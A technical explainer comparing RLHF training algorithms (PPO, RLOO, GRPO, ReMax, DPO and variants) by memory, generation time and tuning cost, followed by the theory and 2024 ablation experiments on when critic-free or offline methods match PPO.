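Removing a component eliminates some settings but can add others. RLOO and GRPO drop the critic, along with its learning rate and $\lambda$, but need a group size. Removing the reference model from DPO adds a margin. For a fixed batch size, larger groups also mean fewer distinct prompts. A batch of 1,024 completions covers 256 prompts with four completions each, but only 16 prompts with 64 each. Wei and colleagues used a rule that ties group size to batch size, with a maximum of 16 in their mathematics experiments.

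The model counts below assume that the online methods use a learned reward model. Replacing it with an automatic check of the answer would reduce each of their counts by one. All the algorithms also need a learning rate and a batch size.

| Algorithm | Models in memory | Online or offline | Main hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4: policy, critic, reward, reference | Online | $\beta$, $\lambda$, $\varepsilon$, critic learning rate, updates per batch |
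| REINFORCE | 3: policy, reward, reference | Online | $\beta$ |
| RLOO | 3: policy, reward, reference | Online | $\beta$, group size |
| ReMax | 3: policy, reward, reference | Online | $\beta$ |
| GRPO | 3: policy, reward, reference | Online | $\beta$, $\varepsilon$, group size, updates per batch |
| Dr. GRPO | 2: policy, reward (3 with a KL penalty) | Online | $\varepsilon$, group size, updates per batch |
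| RAFT | 2: policy, reward (3 with a KL penalty) | Online, in rounds | Completions per prompt, training per round |
| DPO | 2: policy, reference | Offline | $\beta$, passes through the data |
| SimPO | 1: policy | Offline | $\beta$, margin $\gamma$, passes through the data |

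## How much memory, generation and tuning each algorithm costs

PPO holds four models in memory and RLOO holds three. RLOO reduces memory use by much more than a quarter, because the model it drops is one that PPO trains, and training a model takes about eight times as much memory as running it.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A frozen model needs memory only for its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. Each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes, because memory must also hold its gradient (2 bytes), a 32-bit copy of the weight that can register very small updates (4 bytes), and the two running averages kept by Adam, the standard optimizer (8 bytes).

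As an illustration, suppose every model has 7 billion parameters. Each trained model then takes 112 GB and each frozen one 14 GB.

| Algorithm | Trained models | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 224 GB | 28 GB | 252 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO | 112 GB | 28 GB | 140 GB |
| DPO | 112 GB | 14 GB | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | 112 GB | none | 112 GB |

Dropping PPO's critic saves 112 GB of memory, or 44%. Switching from RLOO to DPO saves only another 14 to 28 GB. GRPO with the reward model replaced by an automatic check needs 126 GB, the same as ordinary DPO.

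The last row is possible because DPO trains on a fixed set of completions. A developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, store the probabilities and unload the model. An online method can't do this because it generates its completions during training.

These totals leave out activations (the intermediate results stored to compute gradients) and the cache a model builds while generating text. Both can be large, and they grow with the number and length of completions. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) estimated that full PPO training of Llama-7B would need about 220 GB per GPU even with a batch size of one, including 101 GB for activations. *MetroRLHF* (Cui and Cheng, 2025) describes memory during the policy update as a barrier to using RLHF at all, especially with long completions. Dropping the critic removes its activations but not the policy's.

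Measurements on real hardware are close to the calculation. Li and colleagues found that ReMax used about 46% less memory than PPO when training Llama-2-7B on 80 GB A800 GPUs. The critic and everything needed to train it used 46% of PPO's memory, while the reward model used 4%.

In an earlier experiment on four 80 GB A100s, Li and colleagues found that PPO ran out of memory, while ReMax had room for a batch of 104. PPO ran out even though its 252 GB is less than the GPUs' combined 320 GB, because the team used ZeRO-2, which divides gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs but puts a full copy of every model's weights on each one. With the byte counts above, PPO would need about 105 GB per GPU and ReMax about 67 GB.

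*Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), a Hugging Face post announcing RLOO for its TRL training library, reports a larger memory saving of 50–70%, depending on model size. Removing a critic the same size as the policy can't save much more than half the memory, because the policy needs as much as the critic did. Savings near 70% are therefore probably due partly to differences between the two implementations.

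### Small critics, shared weights and offloading

The 44% saving depends on the critic being as large as the policy and having all its parameters trained. A critic with 1 billion parameters would take 16 GB, so PPO would need 156 GB, compared with RLOO's 140 GB. For the largest InstructGPT model, which has a 175-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter critic, dropping the critic would save about 3% by the same arithmetic. *ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for RLHF training, tests a 70-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter critic. Dropping that critic would save about 8%, assuming the reward model is equally small.

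Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also shrinks the memory gap. It freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, so only a tiny share of the parameters needs 16 bytes each. PPO's four 7-billion-parameter models then take about 56 GB, including 14 GB for the critic. Santacroce and colleagues measured 53 GB for the models and 68 GB in total on an A100.

They then put all four models on one set of weights, with one adapter for the policy and another for the critic. Switching both adapters off recovers the reference model and the reward model. The models now took only 16 GB, which let the team raise the batch size from one to four, and the time per sample fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. PPO still had a critic, but it added almost no memory.

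Using one model both to write answers and to judge them has drawbacks. The developer has to train it for both tasks on the same comparison data. With GPT-4 as the judge, the shared version won more often than ordinary LoRA-based PPO at 7 billion parameters but less often at 1.3 billion.

LoRA doesn't always save enough memory for cheap hardware. In the *PocketRL* (2026) tests, reinforcement learning with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB. Two gradient-compression methods did fit on the card, using 28.0 and 21.5 GiB.

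A developer can also offload the optimizer's data to the computer's ordinary memory. This takes 12 of the 16 bytes per trained parameter off the GPU, so in the illustration PPO drops to 84 GB and RLOO to 56 GB. Moving the data back and forth slows training. When Li and colleagues turned offloading on for ReMax, updates took about 50% longer per sample.

### Why generation limits the time saved

Dropping the critic usually saves a smaller share of time than of memory, because the critic is used only after generation, and generation is slow. A language model generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the model's weights for each one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the weights take up 14 GB. An A100 reads roughly 2,000 GB per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds and a 1,000-token completion at least 7 seconds. During the update, the tokens already exist, so the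 GPU can process them in parallel.

Li and colleagues give a rough formula. If $G$ is the time to generate one completion for each prompt in a batch and $B$ is the time to train one model on it, then

$$t_{\text{PPO}} = G + 2B, \qquad t_{\text{ReMax}} = 2G + B$$

ReMax's second $G$ is the time it spends generating a greedy response to use as a baseline. By the same reasoning, REINFORCE takes $G + B$. If generation is a share $g$ of PPO's time, dropping the critic saves at most $(1-g)/2$ of that time.

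Published measurements of $g$ vary widely. In the ReMax experiments, which used offloading on four A100s, generation took about 9% of PPO's step time (5.1 of 58 seconds). The paper on the training framework *OpenRLHF* (2024) reports 80% for Llama-2-7B on A100s. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 95% for a 13-billion-parameter model on Google TPUs.

| PPO run | Share of time spent generating | Most that dropping the critic could save |
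|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 9% | 46% |
| *OpenRLHF*, 7 billion parameters | 80% | 10% |
| Ivison and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | over 95% | under 3% |

Differences in setup probably explain most of this. In the ReMax experiments, offloading slowed the updates and the samples were only 512 tokens long. Ivison and colleagues generated just 64 completions at a time on a large group of chips, which used them inefficiently. Still, Li and colleagues justified ReMax's speed by saying that generation usually takes much less time than training, and the other two measurements contradict that. With the *OpenRLHF* proportions, a 100-second PPO step would become a 170-second ReMax step if the second completion doubled the generation time. A good system can avoid some of that increase, as *ReaL* does by running ReMax's two generation calls at the same time.

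In Li and colleagues' own setup, with offloading on four A100s, one pass through 45,000 samples took 6.0 hours with PPO and 2.8 hours with ReMax. Each ReMax step was 1.6 times as fast, and the freed memory allowed a batch a third larger. The final version of the paper reports an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. Hugging Face reports that RLOO ran twice as fast as PPO with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9-billion-parameter one. By the formula, the speed-up could be at most twofold even if generation took no time, so the rest must come from something else, such as larger batches.

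### What extra completions cost

Generating extra completions can use up the time that RLOO and GRPO save. For example, a PPO step might take 100 seconds, with 80 for generation and 10 for training each of its two models. An RLOO step that generates the same total number of completions would take 90 seconds. With the same number of prompts and four completions for each, it could take up to 360 seconds.

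Generating more completions often adds much less time than their number suggests. Once a GPU has read a model's weights, it can use them for many completions at once, so Sheng, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Laminar* that generating a batch of 64 takes nearly as little time per token as a batch of fewer than 8. When Ivison and colleagues went from one completion per prompt to two in a large-batch version of PPO, training time rose from 12 hours to 16. With a large enough batch, the GPUs' arithmetic speed becomes the main limit, and doubling the number of completions roughly doubles the time. This limit was reached in the *ReaL* tests, where GRPO's groups made the batch eight times as large.

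Extra completions are worth generating only if the policy learns from them. Hugging Face's first version of RLOO wasted many of them because it kept PPO's clipping but applied it to the probability of the whole completion. Small rounding differences between generation and training added up over the tokens, so clipping removed the gradient for 20–40% of each batch, compared with about 3% in PPO. RLOO as Ahmadian and colleagues defined it has no clipping, so the problem came from Hugging Face's implementation.

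Long reasoning tasks add another delay. The longest 1% of completions can be ten times the median length, so most GPUs finish early and wait. Sheng and colleagues report that generation takes up to 83.1% of the run time on such tasks, while scoring the completions and preparing them for training takes only 7.3%. Waiting for long completions particularly affects group-based algorithms, because they can't calculate any advantage in a group until its slowest completion is done. A critic can evaluate each completion as soon as it finishes.

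Better software can save far more of this time than dropping a critic. Sheng and colleagues let each completion proceed at its own pace while training continues, and on up to 1,024 GPUs their system processed training data up to 5.48 times as fast as existing ones. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), the technical report for another training system, describes the drawbacks of running generation and training at once, which requires separate sets of GPUs and means that some completions come from an outdated version of the policy.

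DPO avoids the work of generating text during training. Ivison and colleagues spent about 10 hours training a reward model, then three days training a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO on 256 TPU chips. DPO took 9 hours on the same dataset of roughly 60,000 comparisons. The team used groups of both 128 and 256 chips, so PPO's policy training took 8 times as many chip-hours as DPO if DPO ran on 256 chips, and 16 times as many if it ran on 128.

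Part of that gap came from Ivison and colleagues' choice to generate completions for 64 prompts at a time. When they tried 512, a PPO run took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average benchmark score fell by 0.6 percentage points. They kept the slower setting for their other experiments.

### Cost per run times runs needed

Developers rarely get the settings right on the first run, so the price of one run can be misleading. A better estimate is

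$$\text{total cost} = \text{cost per run}\times\text{runs needed}$$

Suppose one algorithm takes 10 GPU-hours per run and needs a sweep of 30 runs. Another takes 100 GPU-hours per run, but its settings are already known and two runs are enough. The first algorithm uses 300 GPU-hours in total and the second uses 200, even though each run of the first takes a tenth of the compute.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), a relative of RAFT that trains on every correct completion instead of only the best one. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model with LoRA on counting problems whose answers could be checked automatically. He tried nine combinations of settings for RFT on each set of prompts, but used a published recipe for GRPO without any search. The table gives the H100 GPU-hours used, with three final runs for each method.

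| Prompts and method | Final runs | Rejected settings | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed difficulty, RFT | 7.0 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 31.0 |
| Mixed difficulty, GRPO | 27.1 | none | 5.0 | 32.0 |
| Easy, RFT | 21.3 | 30.1 | 1.8 | 53.1 |
| Easy, GRPO | 15.5 | none | 3.0 | 18.5 |

On the mixed prompts, RFT's final runs used about a quarter as much compute as GRPO's, but the tuning sweep used up nearly all of the savings. On the easy prompts, RFT used more compute than GRPO even before the sweep was counted. The starting model solved most of those problems, so RFT had many correct completions to train on, and with the best settings from the sweep it trained on them eight times.

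Chaudhry gave RFT the sweep so that nobody could blame a poorly tuned baseline if GRPO won. The researchers who published the GRPO recipe had already done whatever tuning it needed, so these figures don't show that RFT needs more tuning. If Chaudhry had tried nine settings for GRPO on the mixed prompts too, the eight rejected ones would have added about 72 GPU-hours, assuming each used as much compute as one of his final runs. Starting from a known recipe saves a lot of compute, which favours whichever algorithm other people have already tuned for a similar model and task.

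The comparison also exposes a weakness in the simple formula. Chaudhry generated RFT's completions once and reused them in every run, and the table leaves out that shared cost. GRPO had to generate new completions in each run. A closer estimate for $N$ runs is therefore

$$\text{online: } N\,(C_{\text{generate}}+C_{\text{train}}),\qquad \text{offline: } C_{\text{data}}+N\,C_{\text{train}}$$

where $C_{\text{data}}$ is the one-time cost of producing the dataset. The larger the sweep, the more an offline method gains from not repeating the generation.

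The more compute an algorithm saves per run, the more extra tuning runs it would take to cancel the saving. On Ivison and colleagues' figures, DPO would need at least eight times as many runs as PPO before it used more compute in total. REINFORCE saves much less per run. If generation takes 80% of PPO's time, ten REINFORCE runs take as long as nine PPO runs. But if REINFORCE needed only half as many runs, it would cut the total by more than half. Among online algorithms, then, the number of tuning runs can affect total compute more than the critic does, and only hyperparameter sweeps can settle how many runs each algorithm needs. A critic might also offset the compute it uses by helping the policy learn more from each completion.

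GPU-hours are also an imperfect measure of cost. In the *PocketRL* tests, moving a 7-billion-parameter run from an H100 to an RTX 5090 raised the projected time from 7.6 to 10.9 hours but lowered the cost from $24.79 to $7.01. If saving memory lets a developer use a much cheaper GPU, it can therefore be worth more than saving time.

### Costs that move elsewhere

DPO's low training cost doesn't include the cost of producing a suitable set of comparisons. To keep the comparisons current as the policy changes, a developer has to generate new pairs and get them labelled. At an assumed price of $1 per human comparison, 60,000 new ones would cost $60,000. That would buy about 18,000 GPU-hours at the H100 rate implied by the *PocketRL* figures, about $3.26 an hour.

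PPO and RLOO can also need new labels to keep the reward model reliable as the policy changes. Ivison and colleagues mention further rounds of annotation as a way to improve PPO. But between rounds, the reward model can score any number of new completions without human help, whereas DPO needs a label for every new pair.

A developer can avoid paying human annotators by having an AI model choose the better completion in each pair. This brings back much of the computation that DPO removed, because the policy has to generate text again and a second model has to judge it. Both steps can happen between training runs, so DPO keeps its low peak memory, but their GPU-hours still count toward the total compute.

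## When theory says a simpler method should do as well

The theoretical argument that REINFORCE and RLOO can train models as good as PPO's is based on how language models generate text and when the reward arrives. The argument for DPO is based on a proof that DPO and RLHF share the same optimum. Most of the mathematics is short, and the disagreements are mainly about whether its assumptions hold for real language models.

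### A completion as a single action

Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces to a bandit problem, with the whole completion as its one decision, for two reasons. The first is that adding a given token to a given prompt always produces the same longer text, whereas a robot that pushes off twice with the same force may land in two different places. The second is that the reward model scores only finished completions.

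A few lines of algebra support them. If each token counts as a separate action, the policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $G_t$ is the reward received from token $t$ onwards. In RLHF, $G_t$ differs from the completion's total reward $R$ only by the KL penalties on earlier tokens. Token $t$ can't change those penalties, and their contribution averages to zero. Replacing $G_t$ with $R$ and adding up the log-probabilities gives $R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is REINFORCE. Treating the completion as one action therefore leaves the average gradient exactly as it was.

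The text grows deterministically once the policy has chosen a token, but the policy still adds noise by choosing its tokens at random. A critic can estimate the value of an opening from the continuations that usually follow it, while REINFORCE scores it by the single continuation that the policy sampled. The argument for a simpler method also weakens when a completion includes a user's replies or a search tool's output, since the policy doesn't control either.

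Treating the completion as one action also means ignoring any feedback on individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models for mathematics trained on a verdict for each step with ones trained on a verdict for the whole solution. When each model had to pick the best of 500 solutions, the models trained on steps did better at every dataset size. However, this experiment tested choosing between solutions, not training a policy.

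How much more data is needed to learn from a single final label depends on how the steps combine. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied learning from a fixed dataset in which the true reward is a sum of unseen rewards for each step. They proved that if the data cover the steps a good policy would take, final labels are no harder to learn from than step-by-step labels, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps, $H$. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that final labels require more data by one factor of $H$. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy can take on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples, even when transitions are deterministic, as they are in text.

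Learning is much harder if a solution earns a reward only when every step is right. Ren and Xie show that a learner with a fixed dataset may then need on the order of $2^H$ examples for solutions with $H$ steps, or about a million for 20 steps. Nearly every attempt scores zero, and a zero doesn't show which step failed. This is a worst case, and a policy that already solves some of the problems and generates new attempts is in a better position.

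Neither result is a reason to prefer PPO to REINFORCE. PPO's critic learns from the same final scores, so the coarse labels hurt both algorithms. The critic may use those labels more efficiently, but these results don't show whether it does.

### Why a baseline is safe and bootstrapping is not

REINFORCE and RLOO reduce noise by subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward. For a fixed prompt, the subtraction changes the average gradient by $-b$ times

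$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the sampled completion, as RLOO's baseline is, because otherwise $b$ can't be moved outside the average.

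The baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its average. Suppose a policy chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, A earns 1 and B earns 0, and the policy's one parameter is the difference between their logits. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With no baseline, a sample of A gives a gradient of 0.5 and a sample of B gives 0, for an average of 0.25. With $b=0.5$, both samples give exactly 0.25, so the noise disappears. With $b=5$, far above either reward, the samples give −2 and 2.5. The average is still 0.25, but estimating it accurately takes many samples.

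The same proof also applies to PPO's critic when $\lambda=1$, because the critic's prediction is then used only as a baseline that depends on the text before each token.

At lower values of $\lambda$, PPO bootstraps from the critic's predictions, so the proof no longer applies. Suppose A and B are opening tokens, and the critic predicts 0.5 before either, then wrongly predicts 0.2 after A and 0.7 after B. With $\lambda=0$, A gets an advantage of −0.3 and B gets +0.2, so PPO trains the policy towards B, the worse opening, and a larger batch makes it do so more reliably.

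Unbiasedness applies only to the reward model's score, which may be a poor measure of what people want. Critic-free algorithms can also be biased. GRPO adds bias when it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the sampled completion, and both GRPO and PPO add bias when they clip. Even an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to be useful, so the case for REINFORCE also needs a reason to expect low noise.

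### Why a pretrained policy should have quiet gradients

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a simpler method should do as well because RLHF starts from a pretrained model. Earlier researchers had reported that REINFORCE failed on language tasks because a vocabulary offers so many possible actions. They attribute those failures to policies that started with random or weak parameters, whereas pretraining has already concentrated an RLHF policy's probability on a few tokens.

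The formula for softmax, the function that turns a model's logits into probabilities, shows how that concentration reduces noise. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits has an average squared length of

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

This value is almost 1 for a policy that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, and about 0.02 when one token has a probability of 0.99. Positions where the next token is nearly certain therefore add little noise.

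But a thousand positions that contribute 0.02 each add up to 20, as much as 20 positions where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. The argument is therefore stronger for short chat replies than for long chains of reasoning. It also depends on the policy staying concentrated during training and on rewards for the same prompt not varying widely.

Concentration can also limit what a policy learns. If the policy almost never writes the better answer, its gradients will have little noise because it has little to learn from. Low noise helps only if the policy already writes good completions fairly often. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried to measure whether real models are concentrated enough.

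*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation of why methods without a critic work. In a transformer, attention makes each token's probability depend on the model's internal states at earlier positions, so computing the gradient sends signals from later tokens back to those positions. In the idealised setting the paper analyses, where text changes smoothly as the model's outputs change, this signal is on average the gradient of the value function, meaning the direction in which a change to the internal state would raise future reward. An algorithm without a critic might therefore receive some of the information a critic would supply.

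Real tokens don't change smoothly, because the policy picks either one word or another. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the resulting error at each position by

$$C\sqrt{H_t/\log|V|}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. This again favours concentrated policies, though not by much, as cutting the entropy a hundredfold shrinks the bound only tenfold.

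The evidence for this account is thin. Gradients also flow back through attention in supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO multiplies them by one number for the whole completion, so it is unclear how much they reveal about which tokens led to the reward. In their experiment, Asadulaev and colleagues trained 20 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter model, to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. Their formula predicted fairly well which checkpoints would gain most, with a rank correlation of about 0.60. But the answer was a single token, so the experiment didn't test how credit is divided among tokens, which is the problem a critic is meant to solve. The researchers themselves call the set-up partly toy-like.

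### When DPO shares RLHF's optimum

DPO's claim to equal RLHF comes from the algebra that lets the policy stand in for the reward model. For both methods to reach the best possible policy, several conditions have to hold:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy network can represent the optimal policy, and the reward network can represent the true reward.
- The comparisons cover every completion that matters.
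- There is unlimited data, and training finds the exact minimum of each loss.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that under these conditions RLHF and DPO perform equally well.

Coverage matters because DPO's loss depends only on the completions in the dataset. Suppose there are four possible completions and the dataset compares only the first two. The loss then depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so it is the same whether the pair has 90% of the total probability or 1%. The rest could go to the other two, which nobody has judged. An online method has a partial safeguard because it calculates the KL penalty on completions sampled from the policy.

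Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution for any given dataset, however small or poor, if the policy and the reward model can express exactly the same set of reward functions and the policy network can represent the resulting optimum. That solution may still be a bad one. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and using it to score new completions adds no new human judgments.

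Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the preferred completion in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This can fail if the reference model strongly favors the rejected completion. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to write the worse completion, the better one scores 1 point higher, and $\beta=0.5$. The optimal policy raises the probability of the better completion relative to the worse one by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so it is still 13.5 times as likely to write the worse completion.

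This is a real weakness, but the equivalence still holds. DPO's derivation uses the *change* in the ratio, and that formula holds whichever completion ends up more likely. With enough votes on the pair, DPO's loss reaches its minimum at the same 13.5 to 1. Yang and colleagues have therefore shown that both methods can give poor results when the reference model is poor. Their claim that the objectives differ in this case conflicts with the proof by Shi and colleagues.

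### When the networks can't represent the optimum

Even a network with billions of parameters can't represent every possible assignment of probabilities to texts. Statisticians call a model misspecified if it can't express the true function. Shi and colleagues analysed how each method performs when the reward model, the policy or both are misspecified. They still assumed unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measured performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

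| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimum | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose implied rewards best fit the comparisons, which may be a different one. Collecting fresh comparisons during training doesn't always bring DPO level with RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed for the purpose. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the wrong target, a problem DPO avoids. If both are limited in exactly the same way, standard DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and an online version of DPO can outperform both.

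*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which a limited policy makes DPO harmful. Three completions, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and assigns them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where each completion has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. The policy can make A more likely only by making B less likely.

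Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C, and take $\beta=5$. People prefer A, and DPO fits their choices by setting $\theta$ to 0.2. That raises A's probability to 40% and lowers B's to 27%, although B is the best answer. The average reward falls to 1.94, so DPO has made the policy worse than before training. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set $\theta\approx-0.11$, which raises B's probability to 37% and the average reward to 2.04.

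This failure comes from which pairs people were asked to compare. Bad labels or missing coverage can't explain it, because the example allows unlimited comparisons and the starting policy writes all three completions equally often. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have set $\theta$ to −0.1 and the average reward would have risen to 2.03. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO finds the closest reward function that the policy can express, and that "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. RLHF avoids this dependence only to the extent that its reward model is accurate.

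Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each completion in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, but the method has one more hyperparameter to tune. After training with AuxDPO on general preference data, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either. The gain is large, but the experiment doesn't establish that misspecification limited DPO's score. The team compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two DPO variants, so the experiment also doesn't show whether RLHF would have done as well.

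There is a general reason to expect the policy to be the more limited of the two networks. A reward model has to judge only finished text. The optimal policy has to choose each token according to

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\big(q^*(s_t,y_t)/\beta\big)$$

where $q^*$ for an unfinished text is a kind of average over the rewards of all the ways the reference model might finish it. The policy therefore has to anticipate how each opening will turn out. The forecasting problem that PPO gives to its critic comes back inside the policy that DPO trains.

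Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, but did worse than online DPO when they limited the reward model by training only its last layers. Both results fit the table, though the team created these limits on purpose.

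### Why a reward model can help with limited data

Swamy and colleagues found that RLHF and DPO perform differently in practice, even though in theory they have the same solution when their networks are equally expressive. The team trained Pythia models to summarise online posts, using the same starting model, comparisons, loss function and hyperparameters for both methods. For the offline version, they ran DPO on the original human comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 completions per prompt, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the team ran DPO on the best and worst. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the team used less of the data.

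The team then tested possible explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra completions simply made optimisation easier. The KL penalty couldn't explain the gap, because both versions used the same one. But they found that an ordinary reward model predicted preferences outside the training data more accurately than a policy used as a reward model, even though both started from the same network and were trained on the same data.

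Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A network needs fewer examples to learn a simple rule for judging than to learn a complicated way of writing. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas DPO searches among all policies. With unlimited data, reinforcement learning would lose this advantage.

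If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The team asked for two-word summaries, which take little planning to write, and the advantage fell to about 1 point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on word overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging then requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this test. The two-word result could also arise because there are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain this way.

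Shi and colleagues formalize this idea in a theorem about two-token completions whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to $d/n$. DPO's policy has to learn the reward combined with the reference model's probabilities, and that combination is no longer simple even though the reward is.

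The difference is modest for realistic numbers. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which 4.2–7.5% of features mattered. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 features, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. With these numbers, and if we ignore unknown constants, reward modelling would need about a third to two thirds as many comparisons as DPO. The faster rate also requires a method that searches for the best small set of features, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do. Still, when Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 in the ordinary way on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model did better than DPO's implied rewards as the data shrank.

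The online method in the summarisation experiments was a version of DPO with no critic, so none of this favours PPO in particular. If the explanation is right, it supports keeping the reward model and the online loop while simplifying everything else.

### Predicting the winner for a real model

A developer can't tell before training which row of the table applies, because nobody knows how to check whether a 7-billion-parameter network can represent the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues instead use their theory to interpret earlier experiments. They argue that DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 experiments because the reward model was weak, and that PPO won in Ivison and colleagues' experiments because the reward model was good. Both explanations are plausible, but these results could hardly have contradicted the theory, since it allows either method to win when the reward model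 can't represent the true reward and the policy network can't represent the optimal policy.

The theorems also describe policies at the exact optimum of each objective, which real training runs don't reach. Developers stop after a few passes through the data, with a learning rate they chose by trial and error. The theory gives no estimate of how many runs it takes to find good settings.

The comparison of DPO with RLHF doesn't help in choosing among online algorithms, because its proofs assume that the reinforcement-learning stage finds the best policy for the given reward model, without specifying how. PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO are interchangeable under that assumption. Which of them gets closest to that policy with a limited budget depends on how noisy their gradients are and how accurate PPO's critic is, and both have to be measured.

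## The 2024 experiments that removed parts of PPO

To test their argument, Ahmadian and colleagues removed from PPO bootstrapping, clipping and the treatment of each token as a separate action. They compared the resulting simpler algorithms with PPO, DPO and RAFT, and concluded that PPO is "not the right tool for doing RL in RLHF". The experiments are good evidence that simpler algorithms work, but weaker evidence that PPO works badly.

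### Two datasets and two base models

TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, has about 93,000 human comparisons. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) has about 112,000 comparisons between replies from an AI assistant. The team trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on both datasets. They also trained Llama-7B on HH to see whether the base model mattered.

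In each of these three pairings, all the online methods used the same reward model. On TL;DR, training ran for 600 steps of 512 prompts with $\beta = 0.03$. On HH, Pythia trained for 393 steps of 512 prompts and Llama for about 100 steps of 2,048 prompts, both with $\beta = 0.1$. Each run took two gradient steps per batch.

The team evaluated the models in two ways. The reward model scored their completions for 1,000 test prompts, which measures how well each algorithm maximised the reward it was trained on. GPT-4 also compared completions with the ones in the dataset, which were human-written summaries for TL;DR and the replies that people had preferred for HH. The win rate therefore compares each model with the dataset rather than with the other algorithms, and 50% means that the model did as well as the dataset's answers.

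### Taking out one part at a time

The team first varied $\lambda$, which controls how far PPO relies on its critic's predictions in place of the observed reward. They trained Llama on HH with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with every increase, up to $\lambda = 1$, which means no bootstrapping.

This is direct evidence that bootstrapping did more harm than good in these runs. It is weaker evidence for Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation that RLHF gradients have little noise. A poorly trained critic would produce the same pattern, because its errors have more effect when $\lambda$ is lower.

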